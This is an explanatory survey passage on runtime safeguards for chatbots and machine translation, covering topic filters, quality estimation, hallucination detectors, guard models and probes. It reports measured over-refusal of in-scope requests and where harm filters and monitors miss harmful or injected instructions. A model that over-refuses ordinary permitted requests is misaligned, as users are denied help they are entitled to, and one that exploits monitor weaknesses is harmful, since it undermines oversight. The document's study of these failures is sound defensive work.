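An operator can also use a separate classifier to judge whether a text is on topic. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* describes a check in which the operator writes a short description of the business, such as support for an online shop, and a model compares each text with it. The check blocks a text if the model's confidence that the text is off-topic reaches a set level, 0.7 in the example. The classifier can be much smaller than the main model. One of NVIDIA's example set-ups pairs a main model of 70 billion parameters with a topic classifier of 8 billion.

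Chua and colleagues, mostly at Singapore's government technology agency, trained small classifiers of this kind before they had any real users. They had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, half with off-topic messages, and used a subset. Because the classifier reads the system prompt as well as the message, it can judge requests to a bot it wasn't trained on, which an intent classifier can't do. On 17,201 synthetic pairs, the best version caught 99% of off-topic messages, and 99% of the messages it flagged were off-topic.

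Comparing embeddings takes less computation. In the same test, comparing the message with the system prompt caught only 42% of off-topic messages, and comparing it with three allowed and three disallowed example requests caught 63%. Both versions rarely flagged an acceptable message, so a different threshold might have given a better balance between missed off-topic messages and false alarms.

Operators who want more control can write dialogue rules. In NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* toolkit, "input rails" can reject or rewrite a message, and "dialog rails" determine what happens next. The designer defines types of user message and the bot's response to each. In an example from NVIDIA's *Topical Rails*, an employee asks "How many free days do I have per year?", the system classifies this as a question about benefits, and the bot answers it. This works much like the old intent classifier, except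 that a rule can leave the wording of the reply to a large model.

### Missed and wrongly refused requests

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how effective written instructions are on their own. They gave each model 21 system prompts that assigned it roles such as bank helper and medical scheduler. The off-topic questions came from a collection of exam questions. ChatGPT-5 wrote the in-scope questions, and three people checked them. These are the English results for a selection of models.

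| Model | In-scope questions refused | Off-topic questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 30.3% |
| Mistral (24B) | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 92.1% |

The strongest models of 2025 made few errors of either kind, while several others made many errors of one kind. Exam questions are an easy test because they are easy to tell apart from banking requests. When Lei and colleagues reworded the questions to look like part of the bot's job, most models refused far fewer of them.

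Lei and colleagues also tried reminding the model, after the user's message, to go back to its system prompt. This cut the share of off-topic questions that Llama-3.3 answered from 30.3% to 1.6%, with almost no loss on in-scope questions. But the same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43.4% of in-scope questions, up from 3.3%.

Results also depend on the test. *EnSToM* (2025) reports that Ministral-8B, given only written instructions, refused 25% of off-topic turns and answered 98% of on-topic ones. Lei and colleagues report 70% and 75% for a Ministral model of the same size.

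In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with the older approach on CLINC150. They gave Claude only a list of the intents, and they trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on the dataset. Claude caught 85.6% of out-of-scope messages, against 58.1% for RoBERTa, but its in-scope accuracy was lower, at 89.2% against 96.0%. Most of Claude's in-scope errors came from choosing the wrong intent. The published F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, imply that Claude wrongly rejected about 3.5% of in-scope messages and RoBERTa about 0.2%.

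The system that makes fewer errors depends on the share of messages that are out of scope. If 5% of 1,000 messages are out of scope, Claude mishandles about 110 messages and RoBERTa about 59. Claude makes fewer errors only when the share is about a fifth or more, though it can be the better choice at a lower share if the operator considers missing an out-of-scope message worse than rejecting a valid one. Claude's median response time was 981 milliseconds, against 2.4 for RoBERTa. *DROID* (2025) gives such delays and costs as a reason to keep developing small classifiers.

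In the least encouraging test, *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) tried off-topic filters on 200 real customer queries to a JPMorgan chatbot for cash management questions. People had labelled 154 of the queries as acceptable and 46 as off-topic, so a filter that passed everything would be 77% accurate. GPT-5.2 with written instructions was 72% accurate, and Gemma-3-1B, a much smaller model, reached 76% after training on synthetic examples.

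Accuracy greatly understates the difference between these two filters. Lakara and colleagues also report the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which was 0.45 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for the trained Gemma. Together, the accuracy and average F1 scores imply that GPT-5.2 caught only about two of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 12 acceptable ones. The trained Gemma caught roughly half of the off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 15% of the acceptable ones.

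Another model wrote GPT-5.2's instructions, and the bank's idea of "off-topic" may be hard to infer from them, so it would be rash to conclude that GPT-5.2 can't recognise an off-topic question. But operators face the same difficulty, and near-perfect scores on synthetic data don't show that a filter has overcome it.

### Follow-up questions and mixed requests

A scope check that reads only the newest message may well reject a reasonable follow-up, such as "And the joint one?" after a question about an account balance. *Beyond Continuity* (2026) uses a prompt that asks the model to pick out the earlier messages relevant to the current one, and a scope check could read those too. The prompt also asks whether the user has changed the subject, which is a different question from whether the request is in scope. A customer can move from balances to lost cards and stay within the bot's job, or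 drift from mortgage rates to marriage advice, which is outside it.

In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) inserted off-topic turns into synthetic dialogues. In one dialogue, a customer who has just booked a flight asks how to get a pilot's licence. In the banking dialogues they used for testing, GPT-4-Turbo went along with 26% of the off-topic turns and wrongly refused 1.5% of the others. It did worse when experts wrote the off-topic turns.

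Once a chatbot has answered one off-topic question, it can become more likely to answer others. Lei and colleagues tested a human-resources assistant built on Llama-3.3, which normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions. After it had answered one disguised off-topic question, it refused only 53% of the plain ones. The same assistant built on Gemma-3 (27B) showed no such drop.

Some messages are only partly in scope, such as "What's my balance, and what can I cook with leftover rice?" Each message in CLINC150 has a single label, so the dataset can't be used to test whether a bot would answer the first half and decline the second. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) says that users often express several intents at once, but annotators for *MIntRec2.0* (2024), a set of recorded conversations, found a second intent in only 4.2% of 3,230 utterances.

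Splitting the message and checking each part separately may not work if the parts depend on each other. If a customer writes "Find my last salary payment and write a poem about it", the second half can't be understood without the first.

### When the message is an emergency

A chatbot can decline a request and still help the customer. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) includes a marking scheme for an account-recovery bot that must transfer any other problem. The bot loses points if it answers such a problem directly or makes the transfer without telling the customer anything useful.

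Someone might write to the bank's bot, "I've taken too many pills. Can my sister get into my account?" If the scope check classifies the message as a question about account access, the bot may explain how to add a joint holder. If the check classifies it as off-topic because of the pills, the bot may say that it can only help with banking. Either reply could be disastrous. The tests by Lei and Sreedhar's groups count a refusal as correct for any off-topic message, so a bot could get a perfect score on them and still send the second reply.

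The operator needs an emergency check that runs on every message and overrides any decision that a request is out of scope. It should immediately give the person an emergency contact and bring in a member of staff if one is available. The law also requires this of some chatbots in some places. The check can have many more false alarms than a topic filter, because an unnecessary emergency number delays the customer by only a few seconds. It must also cover emergencies that aren't medical. For example, some customers will report a gas leak to an energy company's bot even if it was built only for billing.

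## Checking the output: bad translations and unsupported answers

A system can respond incorrectly even when a request is familiar, harmless and within the system's job. Output checks are used to find such errors after the model has finished writing. For translators, the main output check is quality estimation, which predicts how good a translation is without a human reference translation. A chatbot's operator can compare an answer with documents or with other answers to the same question, or measure the model's uncertainty as it wrote the answer.

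### Learning from human ratings

A quality estimation model learns from translations that people have already judged. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of collecting these judgements. In Error Span Annotation, raters mark the errors and then score the translation from 0 to 100, where 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics, raters also label the type of each error, and a formula calculates the score, usually by subtracting one point for each minor error and five for each major one, so a translation with two minor errors and one major error scores −7.

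In a typical design, a pretrained multilingual network turns the source s and the translation t into vectors, and a small extra network turns those vectors into a predicted score q(s, t). If h is the human score, training adjusts the model to reduce the average squared error over n rated translations:

(1/n) Σᵢ (q(sᵢ, tᵢ) − hᵢ)²

If the raters gave a translation 25 and the model predicts 60, that example adds 35², or 1,225, to the training loss. A prediction of 30 adds only 25. COMET is trained this way and is built on a multilingual network called XLM-R. Some newer systems skip this training and ask a large language model to rate the translation, a method called LLM-as-a-judge.

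The finished model returns one quality estimate, expressed as a number, for each segment (a sentence or a longer passage). In an example from Lavie and colleagues, a system translates the Italian for "We don't speak Italian" as "I don't speak Spanish!", and the quality estimate is 25%. An operator can use the estimate for selective generation or to decide which translations to send to a human translator. Other models mark the words that are wrong or suggest a correction.

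### Translations detached from their source

A translation is a hallucination when its content is not based on the source sentence. In an ordinary mistranslation, by contrast, a reader can usually see which source word was mistranslated. Some hallucinations are obvious, such as the long run of the letter A that the Spanish model produced for a Catalan sentence about a fish. Others are fluent sentences about something else, and a user who can't read the source has no way to notice them.

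Early research often provoked hallucinations artificially, for example by adding noise to the input. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2023), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, instead studied a German-to-English model on ordinary text from its own domain. They had people annotate more than 3,400 translations and used these to compare detection methods. Most of the methods from earlier research did badly. The best method for use at runtime was also the simplest, the average log-probability of the output tokens. It did about as well as methods that compare the translation with a human reference.

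These hallucinations came from familiar input, so a perfect OOD filter would have let all of the sentences through.

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, measured the detachment more directly. A translation model picks each token using both the source sentence and the words it has already written. Their method estimates how much of each choice came from the source, then averages this share over the translation. A low average suggests that the model was continuing its own text and largely ignoring the input. For the most severe hallucinations, the method roughly doubled detection accuracy compared with the log-probability.

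Comparing the meanings of the source and the translation worked even better. This uses a cross-lingual encoder, a network trained to give similar embeddings to sentences with the same meaning, whatever their language. If the embeddings of the source and the translation are far apart, the translation is probably about something else. The method needs a second model but no access to the translator's internals, so an operator who rents a translation service can use it too.

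These conclusions came from one language pair. A larger group that included Dale then published *HalOmi* (2023), a set of annotated translations in 18 directions, including some with languages that have little training data. They found that conclusions from a single pair mostly did not hold across the wider set. An operator therefore can't assume that the best detector for German and English will also be the best for, say, Yoruba.

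### Added toxicity

Added toxicity is abusive or obscene language that appears in a translation but has no counterpart in the source. It is one of the most damaging errors a public translator can make, because the reader will blame the person who wrote the original.

The usual detector uses a list of toxic words for each language and flags a translation that contains listed words when the source has none. The comparison with the source is essential because a user who wants to know what an insulting message means needs a translation that is also insulting, and a harm filter that looked only at the output might block it.

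*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2023) measured added toxicity in translations of English sentences about many kinds of people into 164 languages. Between 0% and 5% of translations contained added toxicity, depending on the language, and the share tended to be highest for languages with little training data. In most of the languages, toxicity was related to how much the source contributed to the output, which suggests that some of it is hallucination.

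Word lists are fast and easy to inspect, but they miss threats and slurs phrased in ordinary words. For example, a list that covers a language's common insults may have no entry for "attack". Word lists also raise false alarms when a listed word has an innocent meaning.

### A mistranslation that led to an arrest

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. The post was a photograph of him next to a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". According to *Haaretz*, Facebook's automatic translation turned the caption into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The police questioned him for several hours and released him when they realised the mistake.

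A toxicity list probably would not have stopped this error, since neither translation contains an obscenity. Comparing the two translations would have been misleading, because they had the same hostile meaning. An OOD filter might have flagged the caption if its spelling or dialect was rare in the training data, but Facebook has published no scores for the caption, and one or two words give any detector very little information.

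The most promising automatic check uses a second model to compare the meaning of the source text with that of the translation. "Good morning" and "attack them" should have very different embeddings, so the check should catch an Arabic caption that means the first but is translated as the second. But this works only if the second model encodes the Arabic correctly, and an encoder trained on similar text could easily misinterpret the same word that the translator did. If both models had processed the caption as a form of the verb "to hurt", the mistranslation would have passed the check.

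An error like this one also calls for a check on whether the translation seriously changes the meaning, rather than on average quality. Some researchers work on this task, called critical error detection. *How Small Can You Go?* tests language models with fewer than two billion parameters on it for English to German, with the aim of running the check on a user's own device. An operator could combine such a detector with a rule that nobody acts on an apparent threat in a machine translation until someone who knows the source language has read the original. That rule would have prevented the arrest even if every automatic check had failed.

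### How good is quality estimation now?

The best regular evidence comes from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs shared tests. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic raters on 16 language pairs, using translations from about 20 systems for each pair. They chose source texts that were difficult to translate, so the test was harder than ordinary traffic.

Large language models were the best raters at deciding which of two translation systems was better overall. They did worse on individual segments, where three older measures, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, ranked highest. All three compare the translation with a human reference. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and say it needs more analysis.

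The segment results are the relevant ones for a runtime safeguard, because it has to judge each translation individually. It can't average thousands of ratings to cancel out many of the errors, as a developer can when choosing between two translators. A live service also has no human reference to compare the translation with, so the safeguard can't use any of the three measures that performed best.

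Lavie and colleagues also report weaknesses from challenge sets, which are collections of examples that other researchers built to expose failures. Automatic raters could still give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source, which is what a hallucinating translation system produces. Their scores were also unstable on very poor translations and agreed poorly with human ratings for languages with little data, where safeguards are most needed.

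For its 2026 test, WMT (2026) added a task much closer to a runtime decision. Given a source and a translation, the rater must say whether the translation is free of errors, so that someone could publish it without further human work. The organisers score the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of error-free segments that the rater passes, and FP is the number of faulty ones it passes. TN is the number of faulty segments it holds back, and FN is the number of error-free ones it holds back. Suppose 200 of 1,000 segments are error-free, and the rater passes 150 segments, of which 100 are error-free. Its accuracy is 85%, but a rater that passed nothing would reach 80%. The MCC is 0.49, and one in three of the published segments contains an error.

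Cost matters too, because a safeguard has to rate every translation. Garland (2026) notes in *Pterodactyl* that LLM-as-a-judge systems have gained ground but can be complex and costly to develop and deploy, and enters a cheaper system built for production use, including in the error-free task. The 2026 results appear to favour cheaper systems. The organisers subtitled their findings paper "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page. The programme also includes a challenge set for language models that refuse to translate or add their own material, which are newer faults than those COMET learned from.

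### Why quality estimation is a poor OOD detector

Ren and colleagues tested whether COMET, a quality score, could also serve as an OOD filter for their English-to-French translator, since unfamiliar input may lead to bad translations. COMET's AUROC over the nine test sets ranged from 0.435 to 0.724, and most values were close to chance. The table compares it with the relative Mahalanobis distance of the input, which is an OOD score.

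| Test text | BLEU of the translations | AUROC of COMET | AUROC of the OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 53.8 | 0.435 | 0.389 |
| Medical text | 34.2 | 0.543 | 0.840 |
| Reddit comments | 32.0 | 0.724 | 0.943 |
| IT text | 28.3 | 0.619 | 0.959 |
| Film and TV subtitles | 22.8 | 0.518 | 0.969 |
| The Koran | 12.9 | 0.632 | 0.957 |

COMET is clearly worse as an OOD detector, but its low AUROCs often make sense. The translator handled legal text better than its usual material, and an AUROC below 0.5 means that COMET tended to rate the legal translations higher, which is useful to an operator who wants to withhold bad translations. COMET also gave lower scores to translations of the Koran, which the translator handled badly. Subtitles don't fit the pattern, perhaps because a line of dialogue can be translated well in many ways, so BLEU understates the quality of the translations.

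In tests by Darrin and colleagues, the reference-free version of COMET had an AUROC of 0.73 on changes of subject and 0.71 on changes of language. They rightly conclude that OOD detection and quality estimation are related but different problems. But that difference is a weak excuse for COMET's results on Catalan, Portuguese and Afrikaans, where the translations were so bad that the two problems nearly coincide. A threshold that withheld 20% of the familiar translations withheld only 24.8% of the unfamiliar ones, so COMET missed many translations that a quality check should have caught.

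Copying may explain much of this. The Spanish model often returned a Catalan sentence unchanged, which kept its meaning exactly. A multilingual network that places sentences by meaning, with little regard to language, could easily rate the copy as an excellent translation. Darrin and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the remedy is a separate check that the output is in the requested language. Such a check takes little compute and is reliable for all but very short texts. Lavie and colleagues list output in the wrong language among the newer problems that raters have to handle.

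In the RAINPROOF tests, filtering by COMET raised average BLEU by 1.1 points, while filtering by likelihood raised it by 7.2. This comparison depends on the choice of measure, since on unfamiliar text the quality estimates had a correlation of only 0.21 with BLEU but 0.74 with COMET's own evaluation scores. The second correlation is probably too high, because the two COMET models share much of their design and training. The tests used an early version of COMET, and later quality estimators may do better, but an operator should still test one on text in the wrong language before relying on it.

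### Comparing an answer with documents

Unlike a translation, a chatbot's answer often has no source text to check it against. Many operators supply one by having the system retrieve relevant documents, such as the company's policy pages, and add them to the model's input. The model can still misread or ignore the documents, so a support check compares the finished answer with them.

Natural language inference is the standard tool. A classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Ren and colleagues used this as a baseline for summaries, with the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. For a chatbot, the check splits the answer into claims and then looks for a passage that supports each one.

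Whether an answer passes can depend on how the check combines the scores of its claims. If an answer contains two claims with support scores of 0.97 and 0.04, the average is 0.505, which might pass even though the second claim is almost certainly unsupported. Taking the lowest score avoids this, but a long answer is then more likely to fail because of a single classifier error.

A support check doesn't test whether the documents are right. If the retrieved policy is out of date, the check will approve an outdated answer and may block a correct one. It can also fail to find support for a true claim that depends on combining several passages, or approve a claim that is supported but doesn't answer the question. Like COMET, it is a poor measure of how unfamiliar an input is. When Ren and colleagues used their inference score as an OOD detector, its AUROC was 0.440 on CNN and Daily Mail articles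 and 0.743 on chat transcripts.

### The Air Canada chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows where a support check is useful. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Its reply linked to a page on the airline's site which said that the policy did not cover travel that had already taken place. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and later applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

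British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812 in damages, interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for all information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

Most of the checks in earlier sections would have let this exchange through. The question about bereavement fares was in ordinary English and within an airline chatbot's job, and the answer was fluent and broke no content policy. But a support check would have compared the linked page, as the premise, with "a customer can apply after travelling", as the hypothesis, and an inference model should detect that contradiction. The system could then have withheld the answer and shown the page.

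That depends on the check having the right page. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it generated the answer or repeated text that someone had written. If the false statement was also in the documents behind the chatbot, a check against only those documents would have missed it. Comparing prewritten answers with the current policy pages whenever either changes would catch that error before a customer sees it.

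### Asking the same question several times

An operator with no document to check an answer against can sample several answers to the same question and see whether they agree, because a model that makes up a detail may well make up a different one each time. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) check each sentence of an answer against the other samples and treat contradictions as a sign of hallucination. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works even with a model that the operator can reach only through a provider's API.

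Comparing the wording would be misleading, because "Paris" and "It's the French capital, Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, first group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model can judge. The method then calculates the entropy over the groups, where pₘ is the share of answers with meaning m:

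H = −Σₘ pₘ log pₘ

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot how long a transfer to Norway takes, and the system samples ten answers. Six mean one working day, three mean two days, and one means five days. The entropy over these meanings is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1), or about 0.90 nats. If all ten answers mean one working day, the entropy is 0, even if they are all worded differently. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give log 10, or 2.30 nats, and cause a false alarm.

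Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. In about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the wrong answer still had the lower entropy. The method also multiplies the cost of generation, since the operator pays for several samples per question.

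This check misses consistent errors. If the correct answer is three working days but the model learned "one working day" from an old web page, all ten answers will be wrong and the entropy will still be 0. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and do not claim to detect errors that a model has learned from bad data. If Air Canada's chatbot always gave the same answer about bereavement fares, asking it ten times would have made the answer look more reliable.

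Semantic entropy can also make the opposite error and flag good answers. "Suggest a name for my café" should produce ten different answers, none of them wrong. The method suits questions with one correct answer, and it has to be switched off or given a much higher threshold for creative requests.

### Treating wrong answers as out-of-distribution

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, use OOD scores to detect hallucinations. They liken a language model that writes a false answer to a classifier that has to pick one of its known labels for an image from an unknown category. They take two scores, fDBD and NCI, from work on classifiers and compute them for every token.

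Just before it chooses a token, the model has a vector z. Every token c in the vocabulary has its own weight vector w_c, and the token's raw score is the dot product of the two (some models also add a constant). The token with the highest raw score, â, is the model's favourite. The fDBD score measures how far z would have to move before a rival token c overtook it:

D(z, c) = (w_â − w_c)ᵀz / ‖w_â − w_c‖

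The method divides this distance by the length of z, then averages it over the rival tokens and over all the steps of the answer. If the result is low, the model was often close to choosing another token, and the detector flags the answer.

For example, a vocabulary might have two tokens with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If z = (2, 1), the raw scores are 2 and 1, so the first token wins. The distance from z to the boundary between the tokens is 1/√2, or 0.71, and dividing by the length of z gives 0.32. If z = (2, 1.8), the first token still wins, but the distance divided by the length of z is only 0.05.

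Doubling z to (4, 2) leaves the score at 0.32, although softmax would raise the probability of the first token from 0.73 to 0.88. So in this simple case fDBD, unlike energy and perplexity, does not depend on the overall size of the raw scores. The second score Liu and colleagues test, NCI, is simpler. For a model without added constants, it is the most likely token's raw score divided by the length of z.

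### Is it still OOD detection?

Both scores originally measured z relative to the average vector of the training data. Outsiders cannot compute that average for a large language model, so Liu and colleagues replace it with the point at which the model's raw scores differ least between tokens. For the Llama model in their main tests, this point is the zero vector.

For one test set, another version of NCI estimated the average from training questions instead of using zero. Its AUROC was 0.628, compared with 0.661 for the version that used zero and 0.632 for perplexity. The detector therefore worked better without the training data, at least on this test.

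With that change, neither score compares the input with familiar text. Both measure how clearly the model preferred one token to the others, which makes them closer to perplexity than to the Mahalanobis distance. The test questions weren't chosen for being unfamiliar either, and Liu and colleagues count any incorrect answer as a hallucination, including an arithmetic error. They show that tools from OOD research can help to find wrong answers, but not that wrong answers come from unfamiliar input.

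### What the scores detected

The main tests used three sets of reasoning questions: CSQA (multiple-choice questions about common sense), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra problems). The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The table gives AUROCs for separating wrong answers from right ones, with fDBD averaged over all rival tokens.

| Model | Score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
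|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Perplexity | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SelfCheckGPT | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NCI | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | fDBD | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SelfCheckGPT | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
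| Qwen-2.5-7B | NCI | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | fDBD | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

fDBD beat every older method in all six comparisons, including several that the table leaves out. Restricting it to the most likely rivals helped slightly, raising the AUROC on CSQA from 0.682 to 0.692 for Llama. On Qwen-3-32B, the largest model in the study, fDBD scored between 0.65 and 0.81 and again beat perplexity on all three sets, while NCI fell just behind perplexity on GSM8K.

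The comparison puts methods that sample several answers at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues drew only three samples for each question, where the Norway example used ten. They found that ten samples barely helped SelfCheckGPT on AQuA (0.665, up from 0.660), but they did not repeat this check for semantic entropy. They argue that sampling suits short answers better, because two correct chains of reasoning can look very different. That is plausible, but each answer here ends in a letter or a number, so an operator could compare just the final answers, which the study doesn't try.

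The new scores take less computation than sampling repeatedly. Generating a token took 31.94 milliseconds without a detector and 32.71 with fDBD, an increase of about 2%, whereas drawing ten samples requires ten times as much generation. But to use the new scores, the operator needs the model's internal vectors and output weights, which are rarely available for a rented model.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on short factual answers, as in the trivia set TriviaQA, where an answer may be only a few tokens long. Many customer questions also have short factual answers. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, both scores reached an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.64 for perplexity. A small Qwen model labelled those answers as true or false, so some labels may be wrong.

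An AUROC of 0.7 is too low for a filter that blocks answers on its own, because it would have to block many correct answers to catch most of the wrong ones. An operator could instead use such a score to choose which answers get a slower check, such as a search for supporting documents. But if the model has learned a wrong answer and gives it confidently, that answer would still look safe and skip the slower check. For subjects where a confident mistake is expensive, such as refunds, an airline would do better to check every answer against its policy.

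## Harm filters, and whether unfamiliarity can replace them

A chatbot can give an accurate, well-supported answer that its operator doesn't want it to give, such as clear instructions for disabling a neighbour's burglar alarm. Operators use harm filters to stop such answers. These are classifiers that judge an input or output against a written content policy. When the classifier is a language model, people often call it a guard model.

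### From a policy to a decision

Someone must set a policy on what counts as harmful before anyone can label examples. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's Sing Team AI Security Lab, describes a filter called SingProbe that sorts requests into seven kinds of risk and one safe category. The risks include real-world crime, cybersecurity, sexual content, animal abuse and politically sensitive content. Many operators would not want to block the last of these, so a filter that works well for one company may be wrong for another.

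Public safety datasets follow different policies, so two datasets may label the same message differently. The Sing Team mapped existing labels onto its own categories, had language models check the results, and discarded any example whose safety the models couldn't agree on. The team also generated harmful and harmless requests on the same topics with similar vocabulary. "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" and "My dog has eaten poison, what do I do?" would make a suitable pair, because a classifier that relied on the word "poison" would get one of them wrong. The training data pair harmful requests with refusals as well as harmful responses, so the classifier can't judge a response from the request alone.

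The trained classifier gives a text x a score s_c(x) for each category c. The operator sets a threshold γ_c for each category, and the filter acts if:

s_c(x) > γ_c for at least one category c

Suppose "I'll murder my flatmate if he eats my cheese again" scores 0.5 for violence and close to 0 for everything else. A service for adults with a violence threshold of 0.8 would let it through, while a school's chatbot with a threshold of 0.3 would stop it.

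An operator can filter a system's input, its output, or both. An input filter can stop a request before the main model processes it. An output filter checks the text the user would receive, which is fairer to someone who asks an ambiguous question and gets a harmless answer.

### Guard models, provider services and probes

A separate guard model classifies the text. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, labels it "safe" or "unsafe" and names the category of any harm. An operator can run a guard model alongside any chatbot and replace the guard without changing the chatbot, but has to pay to run this second model on every text.

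*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) timed several guard models on batches of eight chatbot responses of up to 256 tokens each. DuoGuard, which has half a billion parameters, took 41 milliseconds per batch. PolyGuard took 256 milliseconds, Llama Guard 677 and MD-Judge 1,105.

A provider's moderation service does the same job over the internet. The operator sends text to OpenAI's moderation service or the Perspective API and can apply its own thresholds to the scores it receives. This is easy to set up, but changing a threshold doesn't change what the classifier has learned to recognise. In the tests by Ganguly and colleagues, the Perspective API separated toxic and hateful posts from safe text with AUROC values of 0.92 to 0.98, but its AUROC on harmful requests to chatbots was only 0.68 to 0.79. This is unsurprising because the tool was built to find abusive comments,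 and a dangerous request can be politely worded.

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a chatbot's hidden states, the vectors its layers produce as it generates each token. Using a probe avoids running a second language model. SingProbe combines hidden states from several layers and produces ten scores at every token: eight for the type of request, one for how unsafe the response has become, and one for hallucination. Because the scores are available during generation, the operator can stop a response partway through.

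Training such a probe is awkward because most datasets label only the whole response. An unsafe response may start with "Here is an overview", and there is nothing unsafe about those words. SingProbe deals with this by giving the tokens different weights in the training loss. If pₜ is the risk that the probe currently predicts at token t, the weight of that token is proportional to:

exp(β · pₜ / τ)

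Here τ is a temperature, and β rises from 0 to 1 as the predictions become more spread out. Early in training, the predictions are all similar, so β is near 0 and every token counts about equally. Suppose later that β = 1, τ = 0.2 and three tokens have predicted risks of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Their weights are then about 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96, so the "unsafe" label mostly affects the third token. In a safe response, the same rule puts the most weight on the token with the highest predicted risk, which trains the probe not to raise false alarms there.

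The Sing Team reports that SingProbe adds less than 0.5% overhead to serving the model. This is the developer's own figure, but low overhead is plausible because the probe uses hidden states the chatbot has already computed. But the operator needs access to those states, which rules out most rented models. A probe also has to match its model, so the team released separate versions for 29 open models. An operator who retrains a chatbot will probably need to test the probe again and may have to retrain it too.

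Probes can also be more accurate than separate filters. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that, at the same rate of false alarms, probes did better than Llama Guard and two other kinds of text-based filter on malicious instructions hidden in documents or aimed at chatbots that use tools. The best token for reading the hidden states is less clear. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, moving the probe to a different token raised its accuracy from 43% to 65%, but a similar move on another dataset lowered it from 71% to 29%.

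### Misses and false refusals

A harm filter can miss harmful text or block harmless text. Researchers call the second error over-refusal. For example, a few alarming words may cause a filter to block a gardener's question about how to kill everything in a flower bed, or a novelist's request for help with a convincing poisoning scene.

OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that tend to trigger such refusals and some toxic prompts that a filter should stop. The scores Ganguly and colleagues published imply that the smallest Llama Guard 3 model, which has one billion parameters, wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless prompts and missed about 15% of the toxic ones.

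Like OOD filters, harm filters raise far more false alarms than correct detections when their targets are rare. If 1,000 of a million requests were harmful, a filter with Llama Guard's error rates would stop 850 of them, along with about 70,000 harmless ones. Ordinary traffic is easier to classify than OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts are meant to be difficult. But even if the filter wrongly flagged only 0.5% of harmless requests, only about 15% of the requests it stopped would be harmful.

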